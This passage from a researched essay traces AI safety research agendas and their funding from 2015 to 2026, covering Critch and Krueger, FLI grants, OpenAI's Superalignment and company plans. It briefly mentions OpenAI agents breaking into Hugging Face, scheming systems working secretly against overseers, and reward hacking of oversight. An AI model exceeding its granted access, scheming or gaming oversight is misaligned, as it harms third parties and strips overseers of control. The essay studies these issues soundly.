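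Critch and Krueger argue that such a system would probably kill everyone unless its developers worked hard to prevent it. Machines can already operate on Mars, but people need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and complex food, so most ways of transforming the planet would kill them. The argument is weak at this point because developers would not pick a transformation at random. Critch and Krueger accept that effort lowers the risk, but say nobody has a theory of how much.

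### One person or many, one system or many

Critch and Krueger sort their 29 research directions by the number of people who delegate a task and the number of AI systems that carry it out. An organisation counts as one person if it is united enough.

| People and AI systems | Directions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | 12 | Shutting a system down and handing its tasks over safely |
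| One person, several systems | 8 | Training systems in a hierarchy with a person involved |
| Several people, one system | 5 | Sharing control over whether a system runs |
| Several people, several systems | 4 | Finding roles in which it doesn't pay to replace people with AI |

Within these groups, they ask how people can understand a system, instruct it, and regain control when instructions fail.

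They expect the simplest case, one AI reliably serving one person, not to last. Once a developer has such an AI, the developer will want to sell copies, rivals will imitate it, and outsiders will demand a say in how people use it. Many such systems together can cause harm even if each obeys its owner. On 6 May 2010, for example, competing firms' automated trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash that none of the firms wanted.

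The last of the 29 directions deals with a slower failure. A business owner writes a blog to attract customers. To keep up with competitors in Google's rankings, she pays a specialist firm to design the layout, then to choose the headlines, and eventually to write everything. Each step makes sense, but in the end she has no role left. If AI companies gradually took over people's roles like this throughout the economy, humanity would have nothing to trade and little influence over what the machines consumed or polluted.

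The proposed research starts from a "program equilibrium", in which two players each submit a program to act for them and neither would want to replace theirs after seeing the other's. Critch and Krueger suggest using a program that predicts a person's choices well and asking whether it can be in equilibrium with an AI. If it can, nobody gains by replacing the person. The result is only as reliable as the model of the person, and a person's reasoning is much harder to inspect than a program's code.

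Most of these 29 directions could also do harm, and Critch and Krueger discuss the possible side effects of each. For example, methods that keep criminals from modifying an AI could also keep its owners from repairing it. Critch and Krueger chose not to rank the directions.

### Critch's ratings and Shah's objection

In a later forum post, Critch did rank research areas, giving ten existing fields marks out of ten that he called "entirely subjective". A high "Neglect" mark means that few people work on the area, and the last column is his forecast.

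| Research area | Helpfulness against existential risk | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
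| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The earlier agendas fare poorly under these marks. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions, called "distributional shift" in 2016, gets the lowest mark for helpfulness. Critch expected companies to do this work anyway because they need robust products.

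Critch valued research that helps the public make demands of AI companies. A company can say that a proposed legal requirement is impossible if a method for meeting it is ten years away, but this excuse is less convincing if researchers have already published one. He saw fairness research as a response to an existing public demand, and computational social choice as preparation for a future one.

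Agent foundations gets the highest mark for educational value. One of Critch's reasons concerns scale. Suppose people use AI for some operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic. To be even 55% confident that nothing will go wrong, they need each operation to be safe with probability

0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 99.99994%

This assumes failures are independent. Copies of the same system would tend to fail together, so the requirement is less strict, but one flaw can affect them all. Critch still gave the field only 3 for helpfulness, because a better theory of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate people.

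Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, disagreed with the order. He agreed that companies have strong incentives to build AI that does what its users want. But he had still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that doesn't try to do this at about 10%, if nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future. He was also much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the rest.

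On Shah's estimate of a 10% risk of permanent catastrophe, strong incentives are not enough to justify a mark of 1, because research that removed a tenth of that risk would be very valuable. Critch's ranking makes sense only if the risk from badly governed AI is considerably larger, or if extra researchers can do more to reduce it. Neither Shah nor Critch had a way to measure this.

### Present harms

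Other critics think the agendas focused too much on extinction. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote the researcher Kate Crawford, who in 2016 called such worries "a distraction from the very real problems" with AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, explain the argument that money, talent and attention devoted to unlikely catastrophes are not available to people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. On this view, justice for these people has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks.

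The texts partly support this charge. Russell and colleagues cover surveillance in an entry on privacy. They also warn that the income gaps caused by automation may follow lines of race, class and gender, and want research on the consequences. But they don't mention automated decisions that discriminate, such as a program that marks down women's job applications. MIRI's six topics include neither discrimination nor surveillance. Dafoe wrote about surveillance of AI projects and the danger that a tyrant might take it over, which is a different concern from everyday surveillance of the public.

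Amodei and colleagues say they "strongly support" work on fairness and privacy, but they set both aside to write about accidents. A biased hiring program, however, usually fits their definition of an accident. The speech recogniser in one of their proposed experiments could fail people with certain accents, which is a problem of both fairness and robustness. They could have made this connection while still writing about accidents. Raji and Dobbe later criticised the same agenda for neglecting how organisations use AI.

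Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose removing the boundary altogether by counting any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. This affects who gets grants and whom governments consult. Their definition would bring more people into those discussions, but funders would still have to decide which harms to tackle first.

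The charge of distraction is harder to check than the charge of omission, because an agenda shows what it leaves out but not whether anyone would otherwise have spent the money and time on discrimination. Critch's ratings also complicate the charge of distraction, because he was explicitly concerned with extinction and still rated fairness research above most of the traditional alignment topics.

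### Four dimensions instead of two camps

People often describe this dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" research. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at FHI and at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argue that these labels mix up several different choices. They propose four dimensions, each with many positions between the extremes:

- capabilities: whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems
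- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future
- certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones
- extremity: whether to study effects of every size or mainly very large ones

The first two describe what a researcher studies, and the other two often explain why they study it. An AI in use today can have effects that last for generations, for example by changing what people expect to keep private. A researcher who equates "long-term" with "superintelligence" will miss this. Autonomous weapons are also hard to place. Russell and colleagues put them in the short-term part of their list, but FLI's campaigners feared mass killing and accidental war.

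Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of how the two labels mislead people. In 2016 Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon and therefore did not regard it as a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, which a survey about dates could not settle.

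The two authors recommended that researchers state their assumptions. They praised Dafoe for being open about his focus on extreme risks, but wanted him to explain more of his reasons. They preferred to study the medium- and long-term effects of current and somewhat better AI, because few others did. Baum (2020) also examined the medium term in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommended looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when it may be possible to foresee a technology's effects and still change them.

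The four dimensions are a clear improvement for anyone trying to find out what a colleague believes. They can't resolve moral disagreements, such as whether people alive today matter more than future generations, and Prunkl and Whittlestone don't claim they can.

### Measuring the distance between safety and ethics

Two studies have tried to measure how separate AI ethics and AI safety are. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,550 papers up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety had no comparable conference, so they took 1,780 papers from an earlier review and the websites of laboratories and individuals. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories.

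Discrimination was by far the most common risk in the ethics papers, while safety papers most often dealt with badly specified or poorly tested systems. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in the research, which safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning, a method absent from the ethics papers.

But both fields studied seven of the same kinds of risk, including misuse, unreliable benchmarks and models that nobody can explain. Both also studied distributional shift, though safety researchers asked whether a system still performs well in new conditions and ethics researchers asked whether it still treats groups fairly. The wording of their abstracts had also grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have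 contributed by making all scientific prose more alike.

The sample leaves out blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their newest work, and ethics papers from other conferences and journals. The researchers counted GovAI's papers as safety papers, which explains some of the overlap on governance. A second person's judgement would also have helped, since titles and abstracts leave room for interpretation.

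Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about half.

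The method itself creates some of this separation. A joint paper helps to classify everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to end up in the same field. The figure also depends on which field the method assigns to people who have written both safety and ethics papers, about 51% of authors with at least two papers. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot, by definition, have a joint paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, so every collaboration between the fields includes at least one person with a mixed record.

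A few prolific people hold the whole co-author network together, whatever their subject. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection between the two fields is fragile. But the figure was still 86.4% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so this headline result is also weaker than it looks.

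Chains of up to five collaborations provide better evidence of a modest gap between the fields. They connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. However, they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are less closely connected to each other than to safety researchers. For chains of up to seven, the gap is no longer statistically significant.

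The study leaves out journals and preprints, and researchers can influence each other without writing a paper together. Its data begin in 2020, after all four agendas in the table had appeared, so it can't show whether the agendas helped cause the separation. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the fields build shared tests, such as one that checks whether a model can resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly at the same time. Researchers could start on such a test without first agreeing whether extinction or discrimination matters more.

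## How grants and company teams turned agendas into work

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's priorities were the first of these agendas to come with substantial funding. In January 2015, within weeks of the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The open letter had committed its signatories to very little, but their support was enough to persuade Musk. He explained that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and that he agreed with them (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015).

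### The 2015 grant round

On 22 January the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a request for proposals, a funder's public call for projects on topics it has listed. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists verification, validity, security and control as the computer science topics, as the priorities document did. Applicants could also study whether governments should ban some autonomous weapons, or how a society with little employment could flourish. For larger grants to policy centres, FLI reused the six criteria for judging a policy. Funders in this history rarely used an agenda's own wording in their instructions, as FLI did here. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on education and 15% on law, ethics and economics together.

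FLI prioritised work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was at the time. It also wanted projects that ordinary funders of basic research, such as the US National Science Foundation, would reject as too speculative or too far from the mainstream. FLI advertised in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, so it was not looking only for people who already worried about superintelligence.

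The selection took just over five months:

1. By 1 March about 300 teams had sent short proposals. They asked for about $100 million in total, according to Tegmark's post *AI grant results* (2015).
2. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals of 15 to 20 pages, due on 17 May.
3. Outside experts assessed these, and a panel settled the awards in late June.
4. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million.

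About 12% of applicants won a grant, including about half of those who reached the second round. The average award was about $190,000, compared with an average request of about $330,000. Over three years, that award came to about $63,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy later noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

Two decisions spread FLI's money across many small grants. Musk's terms required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years, and FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that several applicants thought about withdrawing. It suggests that the pressure to keep budgets low may have driven away strong teams from leading institutions, and may partly explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning, the neural-network method behind nearly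 every leading AI system since.

The winning projects otherwise followed the agenda closely. Three teams, including groups at Berkeley and Oxford, studied how a system can learn people's preferences by watching them. Benja Fallenstein worked on MIRI's problems, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon on systems that explain their decisions, and Heather Roff on keeping weapons under meaningful human control. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, wanted systems to recognise situations that their designers had not anticipated. A year later, Amodei and colleagues listed much the same problem under the name "distributional shift".

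### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it judged that Musk's first $6 million would leave good proposals without funding. It assessed the results in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding bar when it decided to contribute. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some of the eight might have been funded without the extra money, since FLI could have cut other grants.

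After a year and a half, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme's 37 projects, a little over one per project. It also counted 87 workshops, including those that grantees had only taken part in. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the programme and then joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy might have funded nine others itself. People who had helped to choose the projects therefore considered 13 of them promising, though with low confidence. Another eight grants went to effective altruists who would probably have done similar work anyway.

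Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research. FLI had made this easy by accepting any project to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial". Someone who already worked on fault detection in robots, for example, could have applied without changing their plans. Comparing each project with the team's earlier work would be a better test for relabelling than counting papers, because relabelled projects produce papers too. FLI had asked finalists to explain how their proposals fitted into their existing research.

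The programme may also have influenced larger funders. An NSF official contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language like FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the grant programme had contributed. It suspected a similar connection with a project on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no specific evidence. If the NSF did change its call because of FLI, the letter and Russell probably had more influence than the 37 grants.

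The grants also brought together three people who would co-write the next agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in 2016. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four won grants. Paul Christiano led one of the funded projects, and a grant supported Jacob Steinhardt's workshop at a large machine-learning conference in 2016. They might well have written the paper without FLI, but the programme paid for some of their early contact with mainstream machine learning.

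### Careers, forums and prizes

A grant can only pay for work that somebody already wants to do. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on a study by Ahmed and colleagues of how people come to want to work on AI safety. They treated the field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and analysed four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

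A student might enter AI safety by joining a campus group, reading *Superintelligence* and following debates on forums, then take a job at a company that builds language models and read safety papers from the same forums after work. Forecasts of advanced AI make safety work seem urgent, and prizes let newcomers attract attention without a university post. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, put large sums into this community before his exchange went bankrupt.

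The criticism is that these activities reinforce each other, because people who share moral convictions about the far future also train newcomers, judge research, award prizes, and then take the resulting ideas into companies and governments. Ahmed and colleagues described this one community in depth but did not compare it with others, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, particle physics, where a small group of specialists also train and review each other.

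Independent evidence does show close ties, though. In 2015 Open Philanthropy disclosed that MIRI's director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. MIRI had submitted two proposals to FLI. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of someone involved in the decision to add money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a similar network a decade later, in which funders, company researchers and non-profit staff often live and work in the same few places. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

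Researchers defend these habits mainly by saying they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time there are new leading models. Alex Altair, who had recently recruited for a new research team, said it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. David Krueger recalled that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", so people who cared about it had little choice but to build their own channels.

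That explains how the community became insular, but it doesn't answer the complaint that its members "reinvent" methods language researchers already have. Critics of research on scheming AI (systems that secretly work against their overseers) also worry that a small set of authors who expect scheming will over-interpret the evidence for it. Readers of a fast forum can catch a mistake in a calculation, but they are less likely to question an assumption they all share.

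The training programme MATS shows how much these routes have grown. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of people connected with a Stanford student initiative. Its first group had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses in a footnote that his wife works at MATS.

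### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

Many of these newcomers now join AI companies, which have written their own safety agendas. The most ambitious was OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which set a four-year deadline for solving the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team responsible for this work. Leike was also lead author of the 2018 proposal to train agents on a learned model of what users want, which already included using AI to help the person judging the results.

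OpenAI's starting point was that its existing methods rely on people to judge what a model does, and that people won't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then to give it vast amounts of computing power. Getting to the first such system would take three steps:

- train it with the help of other AI systems that assess work too difficult for people to judge, and study how it behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise
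- check the result by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model
- deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether these checks catch the worst of them

The last step is the cleverest, because the researchers know what the checks should find. But a method that finds a planted flaw may miss one that arose in training, especially in a more capable model. The plan also gave machines the kind of work that MIRI had warned against delegating. Starting with a system no more capable than a person reduces that danger, since people can still follow its reasoning, but the danger returns when the automated researcher starts aligning systems smarter than itself.

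### The promised computing power

OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that. One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The readings that this person described then give very different amounts:

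| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 |

A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of the same 100 units, it breaks the promise on the first two readings but is consistent with the third. OpenAI could also have argued that it promised the computing power for work on the problem, not to one team, since it expected other teams to contribute. All three readings take the 20% from what the company had secured by July 2023, so if its computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

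None of this helps OpenAI's case much, because it disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, long before any large final allocation of compute was due. Kahn's sources said managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. Most of the sources thought the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost influence when Altman returned. One said it had existed from the beginning. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He resigned the same week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and the company moved the team's 25 or so members to other work.

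Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and defended putting more effort into testing the models then in development and less into theories about how to make future ones safe. This was a change of agenda as well as a reply to criticism, because OpenAI had set up Superalignment in the belief that methods that work on present models would fail on much smarter ones.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

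Leike joined Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded. In a 2023 statement of its core views, Anthropic declined to guess how hard alignment would be and described three cases. In the optimistic case, existing methods are nearly sufficient. In the intermediate case, safety takes a major scientific effort. In the pessimistic case, safety may be impossible, and Anthropic wrote that it would then try to show the world that the problem could not be solved in time. Meanwhile, it would pursue several kinds of research that would be useful in different cases, including scalable oversight and attempts to understand how models work inside.

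Google DeepMind published a long technical plan in April 2025, with Rohin Shah as lead author. The plan distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Structural risks arise when many people and systems together cause harm, with none clearly at fault. Critch and Krueger thought the technical agendas had missed a similar problem. The plan proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model to pursue the goals they intend, using AI to help people judge its work. They then monitor and restrict the model as if the training had failed.

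Neither company promised a measurable share of its computing power in these documents, so nobody can check them against such a promise, as Kahn did with OpenAI. Companies can also change direction quickly. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind had effectively pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had already called the surge of interest in that subject "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the funders associated with them. If he is right, one company's preferences can direct a large part of the field without anyone publishing an argument for ranking problems that way.

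A company can also discourage research that makes it look bad. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication and worried mostly about appearances. Researchers who expected trouble avoided the topic from the start. This is one person's account, but the incentive is obvious. The universities and charities behind the 2015 agendas had much less reason to fear an awkward finding.

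### OpenAI's return to automated research

OpenAI dropped the Superalignment team but kept the idea of automating research. In late 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap that called for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028 (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*). OpenAI met the first target on time, announcing in *Research acceleration* (2026) a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's research staff were by then using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work.

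The new plan aims at AI research in general, whereas the 2023 project was entirely for alignment. OpenAI reasons that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, but the same tool speeds up the development of more capable models. Whether alignment keeps pace then depends on how the company divides its computing power, and OpenAI gives no figure for that in its September report. It's also easier for an agent to tell whether a change has raised a model's test score than whether it has made the model more trustworthy.

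People still direct much of the work. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. So OpenAI has automated a good deal of the coding and troubleshooting that alignment researchers do, but people still decide which alignment problems to study.

In July 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it restricted its new Astra model further because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Computing power for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59% in a week, but computing power for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model therefore doesn't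 by itself free any resources for safety, because researchers soon find other uses for the chips.

Pachocki was blunter in an essay published around the same time. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he also called for mandatory safety rules. The commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* nevertheless concludes that he is ultimately relying on automated alignment researchers, as Leike and Sutskever did in 2023.

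OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again in February 2026, when it disbanded its mission alignment team, as Çıtak reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026). It still has an Alignment team. According to the job advertisement *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, that team's priorities change with the evidence, the risks and the company's needs. Another group studies whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. Alignment research at OpenAI therefore continued after Superalignment ended, but without a four-year deadline or a promised share of computing power that outsiders could hold the company to.

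### Funding calls in 2025 and 2026

Outside the companies, grant funding has grown greatly since FLI's 2015 round, which came to about $2.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months in 2025, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. The organisation's spending on technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made over 200 grants in the field. Berger credits the call with contributing to the increase.

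The call lists 21 research areas, which Open Philanthropy's staff drew up with their technical advisers. They marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others. The favourites include "control evaluations", which test whether researchers can safely restrict and monitor AI systems that may be working together against them. This is a narrower meaning of "control" than in 2015. Another area is reward hacking of human oversight, a danger for which the call cites the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues. Two of the three areas with the high bar are MIRI's kind of work, namely conceptual research on the risks and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

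The call is itself a research agenda. It acknowledges that its choice favours subjects the evaluators already know and is not a list of what is objectively most important. That would matter less if there were many funders of similar size. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety of all kinds in 2025, almost three-quarters of the total for the funders it lists. Many of the survey's figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice. It projects that Coefficient Giving will reach $1 billion in 2026, although Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically.

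Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, the largest government-led funding call, in July 2025 with money from governments, charities and companies. The institute wanted tools from other disciplines, including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, whereas Open Philanthropy had listed problems in machine learning. One of the project's advisers, quoted in the institute's *The Alignment Project*, supports it for seeking provable guarantees, an aim similar to MIRI's in 2014.

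The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice. One winning project, by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and colleagues, uses the theory of incentives to study how rules around an AI system could shape its behaviour. Another comes from LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build an AI that checks hypotheses but has as little tendency as possible to act on its own.

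| | FLI, 2015 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Alignment Project, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $7 million | About $40 million planned | £27 million |
| Applications | About 300 | Not published | More than 800 |
| Projects funded | 37 (12%) | More than 200 across all its technical safety work that year | 60 (about 7%) |
| Average or range | About $190,000 | $50,000 to $5 million | About £450,000 |
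| Who fixed the topics | Authors of the 2015 priorities and the longer survey | Staff and technical advisers | The institute, by discipline, then jointly with shortlisted teams |

OpenAI provided £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the £27 million, slightly more than FLI awarded in its entire 2015 round. The company had no say in choosing the projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI developers should do the research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. This division is sensible, but it leaves companies to run the experiments on the most advanced systems, and those experiments are the hardest for anyone else to repeat.

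Smaller calls cover some of what these two leave out. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline in January 2026. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the British institute announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 to protect infrastructure and social systems from AI risks. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, offered funding that could reach $5 million or more per project in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

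Funding has grown but is still unreliable. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The AI Security Institute has since closed applications and now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 (*The Alignment Project*). Also in February, Coefficient Giving began to close its Forecasting Fund while applicants to one of the fund's calls were still waiting for an answer. It told them to expect fewer grants than it had announced (*Request for Proposals*).

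## What later research made of the problems named in 2015 and 2016

Researchers have since worked on nearly every problem that the agendas of 2015 and 2016 named, but that doesn't show that they did so because of the agendas. Four tests help to judge an agenda's influence:

- citation: whether later papers cite it, and for more than a definition
- shared authors: whether the people who wrote it also did the later work
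- funding: whether money raised for the agenda paid for the work
- the counterfactual: whether somebody would have done the work anyway

Citations are the easiest evidence of an agenda's influence to check, but also the weakest, because researchers often cite a well-known paper only to define a term. It is better evidence when the same people wrote the agenda and the later work, although they may have been following an interest they had before they wrote the agenda. A grant shows that someone paid for the work, but not that the work depended on the money. What matters most is whether the work would have happened without the agenda, which nobody can observe directly. It can only be inferred from clues, such as whether people with no link to the agenda had already started, or whether companies had a commercial reason to do the work.

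Counting papers is a poor substitute for these tests. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019 and found that AI safety research had increased significantly since 2015. But interpretability, which the early agendas barely mentioned, contributed most to this growth. Research on reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) came much more directly from the agendas, but both areas remained small. Deep learning was also booming, so some of the growth would have happened without any agenda. The search missed most work posted on blogs and MIRI's unpublished research, and it left out verification because the queries returned too many irrelevant papers.

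### Oversight, from human preferences to debate

Scalable oversight does best on the four tests. A year after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how people could cheaply teach a system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. Their method repeats four steps:

1. An agent acts in a video game or a simulated robot body.
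2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

If the reward model gives two clips the total scores R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

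e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the prediction is 73%. When people choose differently from the prediction, training adjusts the scores.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents that trained on the true score in eight simulated robot tasks. The results were more mixed in Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

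The 2017 paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote. Its link to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 grants is weaker. FLI awarded Christiano $50,000 for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a project on systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked. The same round funded work by Owain Evans on inferring preferences from people who plan badly or procrastinate, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. But the 2017 paper thanks OpenAI and DeepMind for their support, not FLI.

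Christiano and colleagues write that their method of learning from human preferences follows the same basic approach as work Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014. Christiano's group made the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks. Someone else would probably have done that within a few years, but the group that did it first was already worried about oversight.

The method then spread to language models. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote a 2020 paper on training models to summarise text, and in 2022 researchers at OpenAI used human feedback to train models to follow instructions. Chatbots soon depended on the technique. Its effect on safety is hard to judge because it made models more helpful and less likely to produce abuse, but also much easier to sell. If that commercial success sped up the competition to build more powerful systems, the research may have added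 to the danger its inventors wanted to reduce.

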